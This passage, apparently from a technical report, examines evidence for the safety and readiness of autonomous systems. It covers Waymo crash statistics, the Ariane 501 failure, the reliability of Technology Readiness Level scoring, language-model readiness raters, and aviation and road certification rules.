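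The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cannot make a stricter comparison because it has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those of drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than those of drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

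The data show much less about deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo matches human drivers. With one death, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not analyse them separately, because it considers the mileage too small. The human rate is also a poor comparison, because it is a national figure that covers motorways, lorries and motorcycles.

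It would be surprising if cars that caused so few serious injuries caused more deaths than people do, since the same kinds of crash lead to both. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But because the simulations were based on human crashes, they could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

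### When old evidence stops counting

The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, which requires the conditions of use to stay the same. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. A regulator considering a permit for robotaxis in a snowy city could use this record as evidence that the company is competent, but the upper limits calculated from it would not apply there.

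Discarding the old evidence altogether would also be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has already driven the 69 million fatality-free miles from the earlier case. They calculate how much new driving the company needs to make the same claim after it moves the car to another city or replaces it with another version.

| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
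|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the company has even a 1 per cent doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it needs 19 million miles of driving. With a 20 per cent doubt, it needs more miles than it needed for the original version. This odd result arises because the original case relied on strong evidence, gathered before road testing, that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver. For the new version, the company has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

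Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the method in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* to a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because it has fewer difficult situations. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace only about 120 summer ones. A company moving from summer to winter would have much less reason to claim even that.

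The 275-million-mile calculation assumes that the car's software stays fixed and leaves updates to future work. In practice, updates are the more common problem. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them up would leave too few for each. The combined record shows that the company's way of developing and approving releases has produced safe cars so far, but not that the latest release is safe. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one unchanged release, which would be badly out of date by then.

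The case for combining versions is stronger if a simple safety monitor stays the same while developers retrain the neural networks. If the monitor prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may change little. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation, but they point out that a retrained network makes different mistakes, which the old monitor may not catch.

Trials may also not be independent. Suppose a team drives 30 routes ten times each, with no failures. If these count as 300 independent trials, the limit is 1 per cent. But if a car that succeeds once on a route will always succeed there, the team has in effect run only 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by letting assessors state how confident they are that one failure makes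 the next more likely.

Correlation matters even more in a fleet, because every car runs a copy of the same software. Suppose 1,000 cars drive for 1,000 days without a crash. If their failures are independent, each car-day is a separate trial, and the limit is about 3 crashes per million car-days. If the only serious danger is an event that would affect every car at once, such as a faulty update or an unusual kind of storm, the fleet has been through only 1,000 trials, one per day. The limit is then about 3 such events per 1,000 days, and each event could cause 1,000 crashes.

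Companies can limit this danger by releasing new software to a few cars first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company expands its fleet in stages. At each stage, assessors cautiously estimate the chance that the fleet will get through the next period without a failure. The early stages expose few people to harm, and their results help justify the later ones.

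### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The cause lay in the device that measured the rocket's position and movement, which was equipment with a good flight record. The Inquiry Board reported in *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the device was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4, particularly its software.

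Part of that software aligned the device with gravity and north before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while after lift-off so controllers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

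The alignment program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The engineers had known that seven such conversions could fail, but they protected only four to avoid overloading the computer. They reasoned that the other three values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but they were wrong about the one related to horizontal speed. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory.

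A number that was too large need not have destroyed the rocket, since the alignment result was useless after lift-off anyway. But the specification required the device to shut down its processor after any such error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is sensible. The backup ran identical software and had already failed for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. The main device then sent out a diagnostic message, which the flight computer interpreted as flight data, according to a copy of the findings in Linköping University's *Tema TTIT62*. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned too sharply to survive.

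Testers had put the device through harsher environmental tests than Ariane 5 required. They never tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the device's specification. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. In the full-flight simulations, engineers used software imitations instead of the real devices. The Board accepted their reasons for this as technically valid, but criticised the assumption that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the device for Ariane 5.

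More successful flights of Ariane 4 could not have revealed this fault, because the value stayed within range on its trajectory. On Ariane 5's planned trajectory, the fault was practically certain to appear. An upper limit calculated from Ariane 4's flights would therefore have been correct only for Ariane 4. Today's rules on reusing flown designs might not have caught the mistake either. The Goddard Space Flight Center's rule for similar environments relies on engineers' expectation that the difference won't matter, and the Ariane engineers had that expectation.

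The Board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. Its recommendations, reproduced in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, included switching off any function not needed in flight and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. It also wanted developers to declare the operating limits of every critical device, which is the hardest of these demands to meet for a neural network. The limit on Ariane's software was a number an engineer could look up, but a network may have no clear boundary between the inputs it handles well and those it does not.

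### Success in hard cases

Testers of conventional systems often save time by concentrating on the most difficult cases. If a computer finishes its calculations in time under the heaviest load, they assume it will also do so under a lighter one. Sifakis argues that this reasoning fails for AI. In simulations, AI driving systems that handled a difficult situation sometimes failed in an easier version of it, with fewer vehicles or more room.

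According to Sifakis, a trustworthy agent must behave acceptably. It must also use its knowledge properly when making decisions, which Sifakis calls a cognitive property. A car that drives through a red light may have failed to recognise the light, or it may have recognised it but given priority to arriving on time. An observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, but the two faults need different remedies and would cause trouble in different situations.

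A human driving test is short because examiners assume that the candidate has a working picture of the world, understands why the rules exist and can guess what other drivers intend. Examiners cannot assume this of an AI system, so passing shows only that it can produce the right behaviour under the conditions of the test. For the same reason, Sifakis gives little weight to a large number of simulated miles unless the developer can show which situations they covered, and no accepted measure of coverage exists for such systems.

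As a remedy, Sifakis proposes building agents around an explicit store of knowledge, including their goals, rules and limitations, so that assessors can examine what an agent knew when it made a decision. Sifakis acknowledges that this is an unproven research direction. Even if it worked, assessors would still have to establish that the agent acted on that knowledge.

Even if Sifakis is right, a low crash rate like Waymo's is good evidence of a low risk as long as the conditions and the software stay much the same, whether or not the car understands anything. His argument applies to situations that nobody has tested, where a safety claim depends on the system treating similar cases alike.

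Testers can check for that consistency without looking inside the network. They can take a situation the car has handled safely, remove a vehicle or widen a gap, and run it again. If the car fails the easier version, they can no longer assume that it will handle situations that fall between the ones it has passed.

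## How consistent are the scores, and what do they predict?

Two competent assessors who look at the same evidence should give a technology the same score. Researchers could test this by having several people rate the same technologies separately, then rate them again some weeks later, but hardly anyone has done so for the TRL. Townes (2025), in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, found no sign that anyone had established the validity or reliability of NASA's scale, about 50 years after Sadin drew up the first version.

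Townes reworded the scale for use in universities and tested the new version. Participants rated ten technologies from written summaries, then rated them again at least two weeks later. Of the 22 people invited, only four rated anything, and three completed both rounds. This was enough to try out the method, but too few to show how well assessors agree in general. Most of what is known about consistency therefore comes from asking users what problems they have with the scale.

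### What users say

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, all of whom worked with hardware. The researchers sorted the interviewees' complaints into 15 challenges concerning system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the scores.

Some practitioners have questioned the validity of TRL scores. An executive at BP doubted that three people on the same project would give all the equipment the same TRLs. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which everyone had read the same definition, but one reviewer wanted a particular test and another thought a simulation would be enough. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale, so "TRL 6" could mean different things within the company.

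Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues later asked which of the 15 challenges matter most, in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016). They sent the survey to about 5,370 members of INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, and also posted it online. They received 167 usable responses, and 113 people completed the ranking. Each person saw 15 sets of five challenges and chose the most and least critical in each set, so they could not call everything important, as they can on an ordinary questionnaire. Each challenge could score from −5 to 5.

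| Challenge | Mean score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating the parts | 1.83 | 1 |
| Maturity of the interfaces between parts | 1.47 | 2 |
| A new component or environment | 1.30 | 3 |
| Maturity of the system as a whole | 0.88 | 4 |
| Imprecise definitions | 0.35 | 6 |
| Subjective ratings | 0.15 | 9 |
| Displaying the results | −2.67 | 15 |

The users worried more about what the scale leaves out than about biased assessors. But they disagreed widely about subjectivity, and Tomaschek and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the order of the middle ranks. People may also be poor judges of bias in their own ratings. The response rate was low, and 61 per cent of respondents worked in aerospace or defence, so the survey provides little evidence about software companies.

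The third challenge is the most relevant to machine learning, because a retrained network is a changed component. NASA's written guidance implies that a vehicle at TRL 9 should drop to a lower level when engineers replace one small part with a less mature one, but a NASA interviewee told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering whether it should.

### Fourteen NASA instruments

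In 2011, NASA's Earth Science Division noticed significant inconsistencies in how teams were rating their own instruments. Two years later, a working group from three NASA centres asked the teams behind fourteen proposed instruments to fill in the same spreadsheet. Each team listed its instrument's parts, identified the new technology and answered a set of questions for each level. A small panel then discussed the result with the team. Leete, Romero and colleagues report in *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions* that the instruments were rated between TRL 4 and TRL 7.

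The teams used the same spreadsheet, but their assessments were not uniform. One team rated every part, including those with no new technology. Another left out most of the mature parts, so the panel could not get a clear picture of the instrument. Software received the oddest scores. One team gave its lowest TRL to simple, commonplace flight software because nobody had started writing it. The panel considered several possible cases and found none in which a separate software TRL seemed meaningful. That is reasonable for routine code, but a satellite that uses a neural network to detect fires would be a strong counterexample.

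The reviewers tended to rely on their memory of the questions, because these were on separate sheets of the workbook. In a couple of meetings, they became so interested in an instrument that they started solving its design problems. They also found it "difficult and contentious" to decide when a system deserved a lower level than any of its parts. They tended to give the system the level of its weakest part, which is the highest level the rules allow.

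Afterwards the group redesigned the spreadsheet. Assessors now enter separate numbers for factors such as the fidelity of the model and the test environment, and the lowest number becomes the TRL. This should make it easier to see where two assessors disagree. But Leete and colleagues did not have two panels rate the same instrument independently, so they could not measure how much disagreement remained.

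### Who benefits from a high score

The person who knows a technology best is often its developer, who has several reasons to rate it generously. Olechowski and colleagues list optimism, competition for resources, a wish to avoid scrutiny and awareness of the money already spent. An engineering manager at John Deere told them that whoever favours a technology "inevitably" rates it higher than everyone else does. Funding rules give developers another reason when a project needs a certain TRL to be eligible.

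Teams can also have an incentive to rate their technology too low. NASA's Earth Science Technology Office expects the projects it funds to advance by at least one level in two to three years, which is easier if the initial rating is low. Leete and colleagues do not report any team doing this, but assessors should watch for it.

The usual remedy is independent review. US law requires one before an official certifies the technology of a major defence programme. GAO describes a less formal review of the Navy's Next Generation Jammer Low-Band, a pod that aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar. Two contractors built prototypes and rated their own technology. In July 2019 an independent Navy team examined the ratings and supporting information and confirmed that the technology was available. The Navy used this finding when it proposed a faster way to buy the system. GAO adds that a programme manager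 can point to an assessment report as protection against being "coerced" into accepting immature technology.

Leete and colleagues recommend more independent assessment when the stakes are higher. They consider a self-assessment and a small panel adequate for an early concept, but want an independent assessment for a claim of TRL 6 on an expensive mission. They also recommend that reviewers report directly to the official who requested the review, because the development team may ignore their advice. This costs almost nothing and should help. But outside reviewers still get most of their information from the developers, so even impartial ones may miss something.

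### Mature technology and late projects

Despite these problems, the scores have some predictive value. In GAO's comparison of four products, the two with immature technology had large overruns and the two with mature technology had none. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Programmes whose technologies had reached TRL 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by an average of 32 per cent and unit costs by 30 per cent, and the programmes ran 20 months late.

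*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA spacecraft programmes.

| TRL at the start of the programme | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

The largest drop in average delay comes between levels 5 and 6, which fits NASA's preference for reaching level 6 before working out a design in detail. But each average covers only about six programmes, and at every level, even level 4, at least one finished almost exactly on time. A low TRL is therefore a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't reliably predict how late a particular spacecraft will be.

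Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages, in which the expected overrun shrinks by about 43 per cent with each level:

average overrun = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

At level 6, the curve gives an overrun of about 29 per cent. Dubos and colleagues estimated that a manager should add 43 per cent to the schedule of a programme that starts at level 6 to keep the chance of finishing late to 20 per cent. This figure assumes that overruns follow a bell curve, and they acknowledge that they had too few programmes to check. Conrow (2011) published a comment on their treatment of probability distributions, *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*. Dubos and Saleh later studied how the number of instruments on a spacecraft, and the mix of their TRLs, affect its delivery date.

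It is harder to say how much of the delay immature technology causes. Ambitious programmes are likely to need new technology and to be difficult in other ways, so some of their delay would probably have happened even with mature technology. An assessment may not help much by itself. Olechowski and colleagues cite research by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, who found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and the quality of the system or the programme's performance. Rating a technology doesn't make it more mature, so this finding is compatible with a link between immaturity and delay.

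None of these studies links TRLs to accidents or failures in use. GAO's evidence concerns cost and schedule, although it calls TRLs "reliable indicators" of a technology's eventual success. Leete and colleagues warn that a high TRL does not guarantee success even in development. A supplier can stop production or lose key staff, and some components are so hard to make that almost any change could make a previously reliable one fail.

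Accident data would be hard to use to test whether TRLs predict safety, because nearly every system in regular service is at TRL 8 or 9 and the scores barely differ. Researchers could instead compare each system's TRL at the start of development with its later safety record, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Why an average can mislead

To give each programme a single TRL, Dubos and colleagues averaged its components' levels, weighted by cost, and dropped the decimals, so 4.62 became level 4. Averaging treats the steps between levels as equal, although an ordinal scale only ranks them. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, also identifies the levels' ordinal numbering as a limit on their usefulness.

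A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose system A has two parts at level 5, and system B has one part at level 2 and one at level 9. The levels are then renumbered so that 2 stays 2, 5 becomes 8 and 9 becomes 10. The systems and the order of the levels stay the same.

| | System A | System B | Which looks more ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, original labels | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5 | (2 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5.5 | B |
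| Average, new labels | (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 | (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6 | A |
| Minimum, original labels | 5 | 2 | A |
| Minimum, new labels | 8 | 2 | A |

On an ordinal scale, any set of numbers that keeps the levels in order is equally valid. A ranking by average can change with the numbers chosen, while a ranking by minimum stays the same. The minimum also makes better engineering sense when every part is essential, because a flight-proven radio does not make up for a fire detector that has not been built.

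But the minimum rule discards a lot of information. A system with one part at TRL 3 and hundreds at TRL 9 gets the same score as one whose parts are all at TRL 3. An engineering manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency. It needed new valves that nobody had tested under the sea, so the valves were at TRL 3, which put the whole blowout preventer at TRL 3. Senior managers were alarmed, but engineers could have quickly raised the valves to TRL 5 by testing them in a pressure chamber.

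The rule had correctly identified the weakest part, but not how easy it would be to fix. On another project, BP gave managers a chart showing how many of its more than 500 components were at each TRL and how difficult each would be to develop. Counting the parts at each level is valid with an ordinal scale, and it shows managers which parts are weak and how many there are.

### System Readiness Levels

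The survey's top two complaints concern the connections between parts, which a list of TRLs leaves out. Brian Sauser and colleagues tried to include them in a System Readiness Level (SRL). They give each connection an Integration Readiness Level (IRL) from 1 to 9, then divide all the TRLs and IRLs by 9. To score a part, they multiply the TRL of each part connected to it by the IRL of that connection, then average these products together with the part's own TRL. The SRL is the average of all the parts' scores.

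Kujawski (2010) criticized this method in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, using an example with three unnamed parts at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. These could be a fire satellite's sensor, detector and radio, respectively. The connection between the sensor and detector has an IRL of only 1, and the connection between the detector and radio has an IRL of 7. The sensor and radio are not connected.

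sensor = (9/9 + 1/9 × 6/9) ÷ 2 = 0.54

detector = (6/9 + 1/9 × 9/9 + 7/9 × 6/9) ÷ 3 = 0.43

radio = (6/9 + 7/9 × 6/9) ÷ 2 = 0.59

SRL = (0.54 + 0.43 + 0.59) ÷ 3 = 0.52

Suppose engineers then connect the sensor directly to the radio with a fully mature link, at IRL 9. The radio's score rises to 0.73, above its own TRL of 6/9 (0.67), and the SRL rises to 0.58. Yet the detector still has no dependable way to receive pictures from the sensor, so the satellite is no closer to detecting fires. Kujawski would report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL separately, as (6, 1), which shows the bad connection directly.

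*Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013) calls SRL calculations "meaningless" because TRLs and IRLs are ordinal, which is also the objection to averages. Supporters of the SRL had compared it to accepted measures such as a student's grade-point average. Kujawski replied that nobody multiplies grades together, and that strong subjects can make up for weak ones, whereas a good radio cannot make up for a bad sensor.

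Sauser replied in a September 2010 email, which Kujawski reproduced on a slide. He wrote that the SRL's developers could present counterarguments, and that the measure was working well for all their customers, who were willing to discuss it. Kujawski complained that Sauser never supplied the customers' contact details. Managers might well find the SRL useful because it prompts them to discuss connections they would otherwise forget, but that benefit comes from collecting the IRLs and does not require multiplying them.

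Kujawski has the stronger mathematical argument, and at least some users also found the SRL unworkable. Systems engineers at John Deere tried to calculate one for a project and gave up because, one said, "it didn't work". But a NASA technologist told Olechowski and colleagues that everybody wants a score for the whole system and nobody has produced a useful one. Kujawski's pair of minimums doesn't meet that need either because, as Kujawski concedes, it doesn't estimate the cost or time needed to reach the next stage.

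### Can language models rate readiness?

Automated rating might reduce both bias and inconsistency, because a language model has no career stake in a project and can apply the same rules to every case. Vasquez and colleagues describe an assistant that Betancourt and colleagues built in 2025 by training LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on about 2,500 examples related to TRLs. The assistant estimates a technology's level from a user's answers to questions in a conversation. On eight real prototypes, its estimates matched the experts' ratings in four cases and came within one level in three more.

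That is promising for models that are now old, but eight prototypes is a very small sample. With four matches out of eight, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. An error of one level can also matter a great deal if it moves a project from TRL 5 to TRL 6 just before a funding decision. We also can't tell whether the assistant was less consistent than a second expert would have been without knowing how often two experts agree.

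RAIL, the system Vasquez and colleagues built to apply their Unified AI Readiness Level, instead divides the work among several copies of a model with different instructions. They had noticed that a single model judging everything at once tended to invent gaps that a document did not mention, or to let an impressive result outweigh a gap that the document admitted. In RAIL, one copy rates the evidence, and six others each look for one kind of gap without seeing the others' answers, and must quote the passage that reveals it. An ordinary program then takes the minimum, and a final copy, the "chief expert", reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

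RAIL was tested on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution, mainly in robotics and computer vision. It used Qwen3 32B, a model that runs on a single desktop graphics card, and was compared with the same model working alone under three scales.

| Scale and method | Range of levels | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, one model | 4 to 6 | 4.7 |
| AI Watch's version of the TRL, one model | 4 to 7 | 6.2 |
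| Unified AI Readiness Level, one model | 3 to 5 | 4.7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level, RAIL | 3 to 5 | 4.5 |

These averages have the weakness described above, but the individual ratings show the same pattern. The single model rated nine of the ten theses higher with the AI Watch version than with the original TRL. The AI Watch ratings put six at level 7, which requires a prototype in its real setting. One of the six had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, and it received level 7 even though the model's explanation described one object as a limited test.

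When both used the Unified AI Readiness Level, RAIL and the single model gave eight theses the same level, and RAIL rated the other two one level lower. In one of those two, on detecting tomatoes, the author admitted that some classes of image were much more common than others in the real test data. The single model missed this admission, but the RAIL copy assigned to data quality quoted it, which capped the thesis at level 4. This is decent evidence that a narrow task helps a model find an admitted weakness, although Vasquez and colleagues did not check whether a stronger model would have found it on its own.

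The researchers had no expert ratings of the theses, so the test cannot show that RAIL is accurate. They argue that student projects rarely get beyond a prototype, which is a good reason to doubt the level 7 ratings but does not help choose between 4 and 5. A lower rating is not necessarily more accurate, and RAIL's rules can only lower a rating from the level the evidence supports.

One thesis shows how RAIL could still overrate a project. Its author had put a model online for anyone to use, and the copy rating the evidence counted this as an operational prototype, at level 7. Vasquez and colleagues question that rating because a public web service is not a trial with real users. A cap applied because of a separate gap lowered the final rating to 4, but a thesis without that gap might have kept the 7. The chief expert never lowered a rating in the cases they examined, so the test gives little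 reason to think the chief expert would have lowered the 7.

RAIL took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single model, but that is still little time next to what a panel of engineers would need. Its consistency is less certain, because Vasquez and colleagues used a single random seed and did not report whether another seed would give the same thesis the same level. They could check this quickly by running it many times and rewording the descriptions slightly. They should also test it against developers who want a high score. A developer who could run RAIL privately could keep editing a project's description until the rating rose, without doing any more work on the technology.

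## What must be shown before an autonomous system may operate?

An authority that decides whether a system may operate starts with the harm the system could do. For example, under *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for managing hazards, engineers list the ways a system could hurt people, destroy equipment or damage the environment. They use each hazard's severity and probability to find its risk level in a matrix, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce. Even an improbable catastrophic hazard is a "medium" risk unless engineers eliminate it. Any remaining risk requires an official's acceptance, and the highest risks go to the most senior officials.

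Engineers can use probability for a pump because they can estimate how often pumps fail. Software does not wear out. It fails when it receives an input that its developers handled wrongly, and they rarely know how often such inputs will occur. The software-testing company LDRA quotes the standard's conclusion that engineers cannot estimate software's reliability as they do hardware's. For software, they instead combine severity with the degree of control the software has. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, show the resulting matrix.

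| Control given to the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: there is time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: independent safeguards also protect people | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

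The numbers are a criticality index, and a lower number means more work. At index 4, engineers run tests aimed at safety. At index 3, they test in more depth and analyse the software's requirements and architecture. At index 2, they also analyse the detailed design, and at index 1, they analyse the code as well.

Suppose a fire detector has reached TRL 8 for three jobs. In the first, it orders its own satellite to take another picture. Nobody approves the order, but a mistake would do almost no harm, so the index is 4. In the second, it advises a dispatcher who also has information from phone calls and cameras. People could die if the advice is wrong, so the index is 3. In the third, it directs an uncrewed aircraft to drop water, and nobody can stop the drop. The index is 1, so the developers have to analyse the code line by line, even though the TRL is still 8.

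The matrix has two weaknesses when applied to machine learning. First, reading a neural network's code reveals little about which fires it will miss. Second, the control category depends on what people do in practice. On paper, the Maven targeting system only informs officers' decisions, so a catastrophic error would have an index of 3. If the officers have no time to check its recommendations, as former officials suggested after the Minab school strike, the software has more control than its category implies.

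### Aviation

Civil aviation engineers also give each item of software a design (or development) assurance level (DAL) based on the consequences of its failure. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic accident, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. Catastrophic failures must be rarer than one per billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can confirm such a figure for software by testing. The authorities therefore examine how developers wrote the program. The usual software standard, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

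At level A, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must also exercise every condition in every decision. For example, if a warning sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that the aircraft's height and the position of its wheels can each independently change whether the warning sounds.

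These rules fit neural networks badly. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a single picture can run nearly every line. Testers would learn almost nothing from this coverage, because the network's behaviour comes from the numbers it acquired in training. No requirement corresponds to any one of those numbers.

In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed a partial replacement called learning assurance. Developers first define the conditions the model must handle. They then show that their data cover those conditions, that the trained model performs well enough on data it has never seen, and that its outputs stay stable when the inputs vary. Finally, they install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because converting it to run there can introduce errors.

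EASA accepts that developers may be unable to explain a model fully. It suggests covering the remaining risk with a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup, or with a switch that lets the crew turn the function off. Neither can make up for a missing safety assessment. EASA also wrote that it would initially accept trained models only at level C or below, and only at level D if the model had learned from unlabelled data. Years of successful flights and TRL 9 would not have exempted a landing system that depended on a level A network from that limit.

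Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for a few applications, such as reading runway signs. They also describe a way to go further when the right answers are already known. A new collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft uses a table that lists the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds. Even after heavy reduction, the table for turning left or right is more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory.

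Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to imitate simplified versions of such tables, then checked them against every entry. In the best designs, the network got at least 97 per cent of the entries right. They stored the correct answers to the rest in a small separate table, which the computer checks first. For horizontal advice, the network and the small table together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table and gave the right answer for every entry.

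This guarantee covers the points in the table but not the values between them, and the real system's tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. The method also needs a complete list of correct answers, which nobody has for pictures of fires. Still, readiness and assurance can differ widely. As a laboratory proof of concept, the system might be at TRL 3 or 4, but there is stronger evidence that its outputs are correct than one successful flight would provide.

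EASA has not yet finalised its rules for AI. It published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025, partly, it says, to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA had still to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

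EASA (2026) also released a draft third edition of its concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and operations in which no person is present. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, the draft would also let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. The 2024 edition ruled out such reductions for trained components.

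The industry's own standard is late. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing it with SAE, to be published as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) says regulators are expected to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so a developer who follows it would satisfy the coming rules. An older copy of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of 2025 as the target for publication. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's current page gives 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still a draft on 2 October. A companion report on reinforcement learning is not due until mid-2027, so developers of a controller like the docking network in the STAR example will have to wait longer.

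This process does not use TRLs. In September, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific regulators a list of questions to put to applicants about the system's purpose and limits, its data, the role of the people using it, and how the operator will detect declining performance. None of the questions concerns a TRL. An applicant can reuse the tests behind a TRL, but has to link them to the safety assessment.

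### Roads

Developers of driverless vehicles increasingly have to argue in a safety case that their vehicles are safe. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without a person supervising them. It lists many topics, from faulty sensors to maintenance, that the developer must address or justify leaving out. It doesn't set a minimum mileage or a pass mark.

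It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a false assumption after release. For example, a developer might assume that its cars will detect nearly all emergency vehicles. An indicator would count the ones they miss, and if the count were high, the engineers would re-examine that part of the argument.

UL 4600 is voluntary. Car manufacturers in the US certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal government does not approve designs before sale. Some states also require permits for driverless cars.

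Other countries may soon have binding rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems. One of the two texts is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Countries must implement the other, the global technical regulation, through their own rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

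Manufacturers must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors check this system, according to UN News (2026), and manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, as well as a safety case and reports on what happens after release.

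According to session minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This is sensible because a manufacturer could tune a car to pass a fixed set of tests, and no fixed set would cover everything a car meets on the road. The drawback is that two national authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. GlobalAutoRegs lists draft guidance with explanations and examples, which should help, but the guidance creates no new obligations.

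The closest thing to a pass mark is a comparison with people. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft required a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Waymo's published comparisons use the average driver, which is a lower standard, so even its large record cannot directly show whether its cars meet the draft's requirement.

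Neither UL 4600 nor the UN approach relies on a TRL. The motoring federation FIA cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the UN regulations are a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Defence

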